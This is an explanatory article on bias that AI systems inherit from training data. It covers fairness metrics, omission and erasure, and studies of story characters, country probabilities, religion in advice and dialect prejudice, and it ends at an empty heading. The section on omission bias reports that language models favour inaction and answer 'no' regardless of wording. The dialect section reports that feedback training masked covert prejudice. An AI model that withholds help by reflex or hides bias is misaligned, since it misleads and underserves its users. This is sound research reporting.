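# Bias that AI systems inherit from training data: omission, historical underrepresentation and correction

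## How a system picks up bias from the data it learns from

Bias inherited from training data is an AI system's tendency to treat, serve or describe some groups worse than others because of the examples it learned from. Those examples may be past loan files, hospital records, labelled photographs or text from the web. Nearly all of this material records how people lived and how institutions treated them. Some groups barely appear in it, while others appear in stereotyped roles or with wrong judgements attached. A system that learns from this material tends to reproduce these faults in its results, whether or not any programmer intended it.

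### Fitting a model to examples

A programmer can write a rule for loan decisions by hand, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed a year's income. Machine learning replaces the rule with a formula fitted to past cases. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an imaginary lender through the process. The lender gathers files on 1,000 people. Each file holds features, such as income and occupation, and a label, in this case whether the person repaid a loan. The developers fit candidate models on 600 of the files, compare them on another 100, and keep the remaining 300 for a final test.

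The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns a person's features into a prediction. A loss function measures how far each prediction lies from the label. Training changes the parameters, usually in many small steps, so as to lower the average:

average loss = (1/n) × the sum, over all n people, of loss(prediction, label)

*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes the score that minimizes squared error, a common loss, as a "statistical lookup table". For each combination of features, the table gives the share of people with those features who had a positive outcome. If 70 of 100 past borrowers with the same features repaid, the score with the smallest average squared error is 0.70.

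Suppose the label is a manager's decision on a job applicant, and managers approved 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women with equal qualifications. The scores that best fit this record are 0.60 for the men and 0.30 for the women. Giving everyone 0.45 would produce a larger average error, so training moves the model's parameters away from equal scores. Deleting the gender column seldom solves the problem, because other features can serve as proxies for gender.

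The training loss does not distinguish fair patterns from unfair ones. In the book's *Introduction*, Barocas and colleagues contrast two patterns a model might learn from data, that smoking is associated with cancer and that girls like pink while boys like blue. The first is knowledge and the second is a stereotype, but telling them apart depends on social norms and moral judgement, and a learning algorithm has no general way to do it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that models reproduce unfair patterns only to the extent that those patterns are predictive. A model could not learn a prejudice that left no trace in the features or labels.

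The average loss over a whole dataset is the sum of each group's average loss, weighted by that group's share of the data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, uses this identity to explain why students still learning English, especially the high-scoring ones, have little influence on a scoring model. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data, and the model errs on 3% of the majority and 43% of this group. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43%, or 5%, which looks respectable to a developer who checks only the total. The small weight does the most harm when the groups differ in ways that matter to the prediction, because when the same pattern holds for both, the model can learn what it needs for the minority from the majority's examples.

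Language models learn by the same principle, in stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which training should make "jumps" the most probable of some 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. In the same way, text in which nurses are usually women raises the probability of "she" in sentences about nurses. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. They first train it, again by next-token prediction, on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of instructions and good responses. They then adjust it further towards the behaviour they want, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a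 survey of language-model theory, attributes the model's linguistic and factual knowledge to pre-training and treats the next stage as adaptation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that pre-training also forms the model's internal representations, the numbers by which it encodes a word, image or person while processing it. Researchers use the term intrinsic bias for bias they find in these representations, apart from any particular task.

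### Two senses of the word "bias"

Statisticians used the word "bias" long before anyone applied it to AI. They call an estimate biased if, on average, it differs from the true value. Barocas and colleagues explain that if Amazon's predicted delivery times were consistently a few hours too early, that would be statistical bias, even if no social group were involved.

The social sense of bias concerns unjustified disadvantage to a group, as in another example from Amazon. The company offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and a 2016 investigation found that in many US cities the share of Black residents who lived in these areas was less than half the share of white residents who did. Amazon replied that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders do not know whether the system used machine learning, but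 the case shows why a disparity can be objectionable even without an error in prediction. Few people would have minded an equally uneven pattern that favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. The actual pattern matters more because of the history of racial segregation in American cities.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the same division to data. Data has a statistical bias when it doesn't match the world as it currently is. A lender's repayment data, for instance, covers only people who received loans. Data has a societal bias when it accurately describes a world that contains objectionable structures. Crime data can have both biases. Police records measure crime with error because they count arrests, which depend on where officers patrol. Measuring crime perfectly would remove this statistical bias but not the societal bias, since crime rates also reflect social conditions and decisions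 about what to define as a crime.

Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, though the reverse does not hold. A perfectly measured crime rate is a counterexample, unless bias is measured against a more just world instead of the present one, in which case the standard is no longer statistical. If discrimination were always a kind of error, better data would in principle remove it, but if an accurate model can also be unjust, somebody has to decide how far its outputs should depart from the record. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly argues that defining bias as distance from the "truth" leaves out both the harm and the social conditions that led to it.

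### Where the harm enters

Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "the data is biased" because it treats data as a fixed object and hides the process that produced it. They illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more cases in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. Her co-worker uses past human ratings as labels to train a model that rates job applicants from their CVs, and finds that it rarely recommends women. He adds many more women to the data, but the result doesn't change because the new examples carry the same skewed ratings.

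Suresh and Guttag's framework, which builds on this contrast, lists seven sources of harm. Three of them correspond to the main ways a model inherits bias from a record.

People may be missing from the data, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Developers may sample the wrong place or period, for example by using data from Boston for a system that will serve Indianapolis. Hospitals may have test results only for patients whom a doctor considered ill enough to test. A group may also be small: if pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, even a perfect sample of those adults contains few of them, so the model has less data about them to learn from.

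People may be present with the wrong labels. This falls under measurement bias, which covers any recorded quantity that stands in badly for the thing that matters. Medical datasets often use "diagnosed with the condition" to mean "has the condition", and doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups than in others. (Errors in recorded outcomes that run against one group are known as label bias.)

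Finally, text may contain stereotyped associations. Suresh and Guttag treat this as historical bias, which can arise even from perfectly sampled and measured data. Their example is the word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. In embeddings, "nurse" lies close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflect that decade's prejudices.

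Each source of bias needs its own remedy. Adding more people to the sample doesn't change how things are measured, so it can help the heart-attack model but not the hiring model. Better measurement or more careful annotation may help when the labels are flawed. To counter historical bias, Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers might deliberately over-sample some cases and under-sample others so that the data no longer matches the world. They don't give a checklist because they want to avoid implying that a general set of solutions exists. The categories also overlap, because a small group can also have bad labels.

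The other four sources can cause bias even when the data is clean. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers studying the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago found that general-purpose tools misread local hashtags and emojis, and that some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias comes from the training method. For example, techniques that shrink a model can widen the gap in performance on rare types of data, because a model with limited capacity keeps information about the most frequent features. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal how badly commercial systems performed on such faces. Deployment bias comes from using a system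 for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a tool built to predict reoffending to help set sentence lengths.

### Allocative and representational harm

A biased system can cause allocative harm by withholding an opportunity or a resource, such as a loan or a job, or representational harm by stigmatising or stereotyping a group. The distinction goes back to a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two co-authors. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, distinguishes the two by whether the harm affects tangible resources or a group's social standing.

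One system can cause both kinds of harm. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone searches for an African American name. If the advertisements lead a lender to discriminate against an applicant, the harm is allocative. Even if no lender sees them, the search engine has still spread a racial stereotype.

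Allocative harm gets more attention, partly because it is easier to count. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of the measures researchers use to evaluate AI ethics, found 198 for allocative harm and 104 for representational harm. Some researchers add a third category, quality of service, for products that work less well for some people. For example, speech software that detects when a speaker has finished interrupts people who stutter or pause far more often than it interrupts others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses all three categories and calls allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias". That is plausible when an employer acts on a stereotype, but it fits the heart-attack model poorly, because that model could fail women for lack of examples without portraying them at all.

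### Demographic parity and the equal opportunity gap

For systems that accept or reject people, researchers have turned the idea of equal treatment into arithmetic. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group:

P(accepted | Group A) = P(accepted | Group B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different condition, equal opportunity, which looks only at the people who deserve acceptance:

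P(accepted | deserving, Group A) = P(accepted | deserving, Group B)

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the two sides of that second equation. The following invented figures describe a hiring system that has screened 150 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants hired | 48 | 10 |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 2 | 5 |
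| Total hired | 50 | 15 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants hired | 80% | 50% |

The system violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points (50 minus 30). Its equal opportunity gap is 30 points (80 minus 50).

Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. The employer could reach demographic parity by hiring ten more people from Group B, all of them unqualified. Both acceptance rates would then be 50%, but half of Group B's qualified applicants would still be rejected. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity, and add that the problem can arise without malice when developers have little training data on one group. They also object that demographic parity can rule out perfectly accurate decisions. A system that hired every qualified applicant and nobody else would accept 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B. Its equal opportunity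 gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would still be 20 points.

Defenders of demographic parity can answer that all groups have an equal claim to the jobs, or that the difference in qualifications results from past injustice. Parity is also easier to check, because it requires only the applicants' groups and the decisions. Checking equal opportunity also requires knowing who was qualified, and employers usually have only a record of past judgements. Suppose the ten qualified members of Group B whom the system rejected were wrongly recorded as unqualified. The measured acceptance rate for qualified members of Group B would then be 100%, and the system would wrongly appear to favour that group.

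## What omission bias means

Demographic parity and equal opportunity compare a system's decisions about different groups. Neither measure helps with a program that writes thousands of stories and rarely includes an Arab character, or with a credit model that cannot score some applicants at all. People often call such gaps a bias of omission. In psychology, however, "omission bias" is an older term for a habit of moral judgement. A language model could have either bias without the other, so finding one is not evidence of the other.

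### The preference for harmful inaction

In psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by inaction as less bad than equal harm done by action. Spranca, Minsk and Baron demonstrated it in 1991 with pairs of scenarios that had the same intention and outcome. In one pair, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it himself. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse, although the player wanted the same result both times. People who judged this way tended to think that an omission does not cause the harm that follows.

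Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that language models show the same preference more strongly than people do. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people. When a cost-benefit calculation conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing.

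Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question, so their advice could change with the wording. A model that answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?" gives opposite advice about the same situation. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, both biases also appeared when the researchers used everyday dilemmas, where human participants showed neither.

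Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the fine-tuning that prepares them for use as chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from this fine-tuning. If so, developers introduced the excessive preference for inaction, presumably without meaning to, and the models did not simply absorb it from web text.

### When a system has no data on a person

*Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) describes a different failure, in which a system has too little data on a person to return any result. MIT Sloan gives the example of a credit model that cannot score a "thin-file borrower", someone with little credit history. Tucker calls these data gaps "data deserts" and argues that they tend to affect people already at a disadvantage, such as those without internet access. The gaps also affect new immigrants and survivors of domestic violence who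 live under another name.

This problem differs from underrepresentation in the training data. A credit model trained on a perfectly balanced sample of borrowers would still be unable to score an applicant with no financial records.

An audit can miss omission bias if it covers only the people the system scored. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from each of two groups. Its model scores everyone in Group A and accepts 300 of them, or 60%. In Group B, it can score only 300 people and accepts 180 of them, also 60%. The acceptance rates look equal, but the model has accepted only 36% of all Group B applicants.

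Tucker proposes that lawmakers treat algorithmic exclusion as a harm as important as bias and discrimination. She would add it to a proposed US law, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act, and require audits to identify people who lack the data needed for a prediction. For the EU's AI Act, she suggests that risk assessments and human oversight cover missing data and missing outputs.

People excluded from a system may not always be better off inside it. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, use the same term more broadly, for the way algorithmic systems treat marginalised populations. They argue that including everyone should not necessarily be the goal, because whether inclusion helps depends on who benefits from the technology. Exclusion harms someone who misses out on a loan, but it may benefit someone who is absent from a police face-recognition database. Even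 in lending, a system could eliminate missing scores by guessing them from applicants' postcodes, which would replace exclusion with reliance on a proxy.

### A six-part definition of erasure

Even when a system produces an output, a group or perspective may be missing from it. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) uses the term omissive bias for a model's systematic failure to include a substantively relevant perspective. Other researchers speak of erasure, a term scholars of language and colonialism already used for the ways people, histories and languages disappear from view.

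*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that researchers rarely said what a better output would have looked like. Without that comparison, it's hard to say that anything is missing. The paper therefore defines erasure as occurring when an object of analysis that should reflect some base knowledge gives a target less emphasis than an alternative that does less to reproduce a set of background conditions.

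The table applies these six components to a meeting summary that skips a speaker, which is one of their examples, and to a translation that lacks a detail because the original lacked it.

| Component | Meaning | Meeting summary | Translated story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what may be missing | One employee's contribution | A character's nationality |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The summary | The translation |
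| Background conditions | Harmful patterns that the output should not repeat | Colleagues routinely overlook this employee | Fiction often ignores people of this nationality |
| Base knowledge | Information that the output should reflect | What people said in the meeting | The original, which does not mention the nationality |
| Alternative | A better output that reflects the same information | A summary that includes the contribution | None, since adding the nationality would make the translation inaccurate |
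| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | The contribution is missing | None |

The meeting summary can count as erasure even if the employee belongs to no marginalised group, because Liu and colleagues include individuals as possible targets. Whether it does depends on what she said. If she only remarked that the room was cold, including the remark would hardly improve the summary. The translation is not erasure, however unfair the wider pattern in fiction may be, but it could be if it played down something in the original. Liu and colleagues mention translations of Iranian women's fiction, where softening sexist language can hide the depiction of domestic violence.

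Base knowledge is harder to specify for a general-purpose chatbot, because users may expect it to answer questions about non-Western traditions even if its developers trained it only on English text. Liu and colleagues accept that the answers could then need to reflect knowledge written in other languages. On this view, a developer can't excuse an omission merely because the training data lacked the information.

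Information can also be de-emphasized without being deleted. Liu and colleagues discuss a news summary that ends with a man who "died in an officer-involved shooting". This wording mentions the police but leaves it unclear who shot him. "Police officers shot and killed him" would be better, given that the media often obscure the role of the police in such deaths. An irrelevant addition can have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues asked Claude and ChatGPT for three female researchers in deep learning, both lists included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man.

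The definition is useful mainly because applying it requires people to state their assumptions. It can settle the translation case, where the dispute is about what the original contained. But two people could both apply it correctly and still disagree about which social patterns are harmful or which of two summaries is better.

### Counting the characters in stories

The simplest way to measure absence is to generate many outputs and count who appears in them. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues did this with 500,000 short stories in *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024). Between August and November 2023, they gave 100 prompts to each of five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each. The prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work or in personal relationships, without specifying anyone's race, gender or sexuality.

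Half of the prompts were "power-neutral", such as a request for a story about a student who excels in science. The rest were "power-laden" and involved a more powerful and a less powerful character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. To measure omission, Shieh and colleagues used only the power-neutral stories and calculated a representation ratio for each group:

representation ratio = group's share of the characters / group's share of a comparison population

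A ratio of 1 means the shares match. A ratio of 0.22 means the group's share of the characters is 78% below its share of the comparison population.

Most characters had only a first name, so the researchers estimated race from Florida voter records, in which people state their own race. They divided each name among several races instead of assigning it to one. In these records, about 72% of people called Maria are Latino, so each Maria in a story adds 0.72 to the Latino count and a total of 0.28 to the counts for other groups. They inferred gender and sexuality from pronouns, titles and words such as "husband".

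| Characters | Stories | Median ratio | Difference from comparison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern or North African | Work | 0.22 | 78% lower |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Work | 0.66 | 34% lower |
| White | School | 1.25 | 25% higher |
| White | Work | 1.34 | 34% higher |
| Non-binary | All | 0.10 | 90% lower |
| Couples of two women | Romantic relationships | 0.28 | 72% lower |

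The comparison population almost always comes from the US census. The exception is the most striking figure for race, the 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters. Neither the census nor the Florida records counted this group as a separate race, so Shieh and colleagues used a dataset that linked names on Wikipedia to countries. They argue that Wikipedia's Western slant should have made the results for these names look more like those for White names. Even so, the exact figure is less certain than the others.

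A higher ratio is not always an improvement. The name Maria appeared 550 times in power-neutral stories about school. In the power-laden school stories, it appeared 364 times for the star student and 13,580 times for the struggling one. A developer who raised the number of Latino characters by adding more such stories would improve the ratio but also spread the stereotype. *More of the Same* (2025) similarly warns about naively increasing a group's representation. Newer models can also leave groups out. In a study of animal stories reported by the University of Washington (2026), just 2% of the characters were female.

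### The 2026 study of nationality

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) later examined nationality in the same 500,000 stories in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*. They found 11,830 power-neutral stories that mentioned a country other than the United States. Only 210 of these used the country to describe a character. The others mentioned it in connection with things like food, languages and travel destinations.

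Nguyen and colleagues compare this share, 1.8%, with the 14.3% of the US population born abroad. The comparison is shaky because the 1.8% is a share of only the stories that mention a foreign country. The 210 stories are less than 0.1% of all 250,000 power-neutral stories. We can't tell from either percentage how many characters were immigrants, because a 100-word story about a nurse working overtime need not mention where she was born.

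The pattern is clearer in the power-laden stories, where the less powerful character was foreign 8,919 times and the more powerful one 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. No character from an African country appeared in the more powerful role. Of the foreign characters in that role, 42% were Italian, and all but two of their stories were about someone teaching a friend or partner to cook Italian food. Over half of the characters from Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and five similar countries were patients who needed an American doctor.

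The prompts explain part of the 61.5 because they described the more powerful character as American. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by replacing "American" with each of 195 nationalities. GPT-4.1 Nano wrote 30 stories for each nationality and each of the 50 power-laden prompts, 292,500 in all. The needy foreign characters mostly disappeared. Only 172 stories contained a character whose nationality differed from the one in the prompt, and that character was always the less powerful one.

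Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an American setting makes the bias worse, and that the change of model had little to do with the drop. They note that such characters appeared in 1.4% of the new stories about people from the United States, against 1.8% of the old ones. But the old stories include power-neutral ones, and the new collection has none. Among the old power-laden stories alone, the figure is 3.6%, so the newer model or the small change in wording may explain some of the improvement.

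Even when the prompt put a foreigner in the more powerful role, the stories still differed in other ways that counting their characters would not reveal. Stories about the 135 countries in the UN's Group of 77, which are mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, contained more phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market", while stories about other countries contained more phrases such as "final exam".

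### Missing countries and missing religion

Researchers can also measure absence without generating text, by looking at the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) calculated how probable each of 127 countries was as the continuation of phrases such as "I live in". They tested ten models from the GPT and LLaMA families, using 955 versions of the phrase so that the result would not depend on one wording.

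Their baseline was each country's share of the world's English speakers, since the models had learned from English text. They counted a country as erased if this share was more than three times the probability the model gave it, or a representation ratio below one third. Of the 127 countries, 22 were erased by at least one model, and all ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. GPT-2, for example, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

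To measure how severe the problem is, Schwöbel and colleagues add up the following quantity over the erased countries:

erasure = sum of (true share × log(true share / predicted share))

Suppose a country has 9% of the English speakers and a predicted share of 1%. With natural logarithms, it adds 0.09 × log(9), or about 0.20, to the total. A country with 0.9% of the speakers and a predicted share of 0.1% adds only about 0.02. The model underpredicts both shares by the same factor, but the first country counts ten times as much because it has ten times as many English speakers.

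The largest model, GPT-NeoX, had an erasure score of 0.46 when measured against population. Schwöbel and colleagues then counted how often each country appeared in the model's training text. Measured against these counts, its score fell to 0.08. The training text itself scored 0.46 against population, so GPT-NeoX had evidently reproduced the proportions in its training data quite closely. Model size made little difference. The evidence is correlational, but it is what one would expect if the models inherited the gap from the text.

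Advice is harder to assess, because there is no population statistic for how often an answer should mention something. Wingate and colleagues created the AllFaith benchmark to test whether models mention religion when people ask about matters such as grief, marriage or honesty. They gave 150 questions to 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Another model judged the answers and gave full marks for any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

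In a comparison survey, 1,125 Americans each rated ten questions on how far they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was around 3 ("maybe"). Across all 343 questions, people's expectations correlated weakly with the models' behaviour (0.257).

The result shows that current models seldom mention religion unprompted, but the size of the gap is partly due to the method. Wingate and colleagues chose the 150 questions, out of 343, with the largest mismatch between people and models. They had also used a model to filter questions from real chat logs, and told it to keep those where religion would probably be important. The survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, so it did not establish what people want from a chatbot.

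The paper is also inconsistent about where the omission is worst. One passage lists questions about grief among the higher-scoring ones, and another lists them among the lowest. This weakens the claim that models treat religion as a topic for philosophy and neglect it as a source of practical help.

### Every answer leaves something out

An obvious objection to all these measures is that any answer omits almost everything it could have included. Wingate and colleagues accept this, and say that a benchmark for omission therefore needs some new source of ground truth. The result also depends largely on the choice of baseline. Schwöbel and colleagues found a serious problem when they compared GPT-NeoX's predictions with the world's English speakers, but almost none when they compared the same predictions with the model's training data.

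A census is a natural baseline for characters in stories about ordinary Americans. The figures are public, and the researchers did not produce them to make a point. But someone has to choose the population. Liu and colleagues ask why a model's predictions should match the distribution of English speakers rather than, say, that of the model's users. They also find it unclear whether the measure concerns the erasure of countries or of the English speakers who live in them. Official statistics also have gaps. Schwöbel and colleagues had no language figures for much of central Africa, so their method could not show whether models erased those countries.

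Population shares make even less sense as a target for advice. Between 75% and 80% of people in the world identify with a religion, but that doesn't mean 75% of answers about lying to friends should mention one.

A survey comes closer to measuring what belongs in an answer, but its result depends on who takes part and what they think they are rating. In the AllFaith survey, participants who were more religious expected more religious content, so a sample from a more secular country would probably have produced a smaller gap. For the question "How old is the universe?", people's expectation of religious content averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Wingate and colleagues present this as an example of missing religious content, though many readers would think the answer complete. A survey could also miss a real omission, because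 if most people have never heard of a small group, few of them will expect an answer to mention it.

The remaining option is to ask someone who knows the subject to write a better answer. Liu and colleagues do this for the police shooting, drawing on research into how the media report such deaths. With an expert baseline, researchers can identify erasure in a single output, without thousands of examples. But writing one is slow, and experts may disagree. Liu and colleagues cite the question "What gives life to the body?", where it is hard to say how a model should answer to do justice to several traditions at once.

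For stories about American life, the census seems a reasonable starting point, as long as nobody requires a ratio of exactly 1. For advice, a survey can show what people expect, but someone with relevant knowledge still has to judge whether those expectations are a good guide. Some findings depend much less on the choice of baseline because they compare the different roles a group is given. In the school stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, a character called Ahmed was the struggling student 134 times and never the star student, a difference that the number of Ahmeds in the population cannot explain.

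## How omission differs from overt discrimination

Omission differs from overt discrimination, such as a refusal to hire women, in at least four ways, though people tend to draw only one distinction between them. A system's bias can resemble omission in some of these ways and overt discrimination in others.

### Four ways to draw the line

The following four systems are hypothetical. An employer's software rejects every applicant who ticks "female". A résumé filter at another firm, trained on past hiring decisions, marks down anyone who attended a women's college, as an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon once did. A clinic uses a skin-cancer classifier trained only on photographs of light skin. A lender's credit model returns no score for a woman who has just immigrated, because she has never borrowed in her new country.

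| | Rule against women | Résumé filter | Skin classifier | Credit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend it? | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| Does it use group membership? | Yes | Through a proxy | No | No |
| Is the person judged badly or not seen? | Judged badly | Judged badly | Not seen in training, judged unreliably in use | Not seen in use |
| What would prove the harm? | The rule itself | Paired résumés that differ only in the college | Error rates for each skin tone | The share of each group left without a score, and what happened to them |

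Intent is the most familiar test for telling omission from overt discrimination, but omissions can be deliberate too, as when a manager deletes women's applications unread. Some cases fall between accident and intent. If the classifier's developers learn from their own tests that it misses cancers on dark skin and sell it anyway, they don't want anyone to die, but they can no longer call the failures an accident.

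Anyone with access to a system can check whether its inputs include group membership, but this check can miss discrimination. The résumé filter has no field for sex and still penalises women. Developers may also need data on group membership to prevent harm. They cannot check the classifier's accuracy on dark skin without recording which patients have dark skin.

The same bias can appear as omission at one stage of an AI system and as misjudgment at a later one. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) gives the example of HireVue, an interviewing tool that transcribes and scores applicants' recorded answers. If such a tool mistranscribes an applicant's answer because its training recordings contained few voices like hers, it may give the garbled transcript a low score, which the employer then sees. Allison Koenecke of Cornell Tech told Axios that using one speech model for everyone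 seems fair "at face value", but leads to different outcomes if the model is biased. HireVue said its assessments help ensure that candidates' results depend only on job-related matters.

Testing the four systems also requires different evidence. A tester can send the résumé filter two copies of a CV that differ only in the name of the college. She can't change a patient's skin colour, so to test the classifier she needs many photographs of different patients with confirmed diagnoses. For the credit model, she can easily count the missing scores, but it is much harder to show that the unscored applicants would have repaid, because a lender who never lent to them has no repayment records.

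*AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of assessments on the hiring platform pymetrics. The team found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits missed the problem because they looked at outcomes in aggregate. The following invented figures show how aggregation can hide a large disparity.

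| Applicants who advance | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales job | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Engineering job | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Both jobs together | 48 of 100 (48%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

Group B does 20 points worse in each job but seems to do slightly better overall, because most of its members applied for the job where more applicants advance. The figure of 29,000 probably overstates the disparity somewhat, since one group will come out ahead in each position partly by chance.

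### Covert bias

Covert bias means treating people worse because of cues such as dialect or names, without any mention of their group. As in overt discrimination, the person is judged badly, but as in omission, the bias may be unintended and no rule names the group.

People showed this bias long before language models did. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes how the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US organisation that sends testers to view rental properties, extended its tests to telephone calls. Landlords turned away minority callers far more often than white callers, although they could judge callers only by their voices.

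A first name on a résumé can have the same effect. University of Washington researchers found that three language models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time when ranking résumés. The models never favoured Black male names over white male names. Adding a human reviewer may not help much. In another study from the university, 528 people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias on their own, but when simulated AI systems advised them, they mirrored the system's bias.

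### The 2024 study of dialect prejudice

The best-known evidence of covert bias in language models comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the "matched guise" technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. Instead of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. One version might begin "I be so happy when I wake up", and the other "I am so happy when I wake up".

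The researchers inserted each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the paired tweets, a word's association with African American English is:

association = average over all pairs of log(P(word | African American version) / P(word | standard version))

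If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after one tweet in African American English and 0.01 after its translation, that pair contributes log(2), or about 0.69. A score of zero would mean dialect makes no difference on average. The team also ran the test on 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because real applicants do not write the same thing in two versions, and found similar results.

Hofmann and colleagues compared the adjectives that language models associated with African American English to those that Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in studies since 1933. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Overall, the models' covert associations were more negative than any the human studies had recorded.

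The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant wrote in African American English and 62.1% when the defendant wrote in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict real verdicts because no court decides cases this way.

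When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the same models gave far more favourable answers. Training on human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model towards preferred responses, seems to explain part of this contrast. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which lacked this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it. The favourability of the covert stereotypes rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training hid the prejudice without removing it. They suggest that developers filtered out overt racism because they knew to look for it, while common feedback datasets contained no examples teaching models to treat the two dialects equally.

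To check whether the models were reacting to non-standard writing in general, Hofmann and colleagues tested them with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could account for the results. The models are now several generations old, so the study is evidence about how such a bias can arise and escape notice, not about its size in current systems.

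### Dialect and accent studies from 2026

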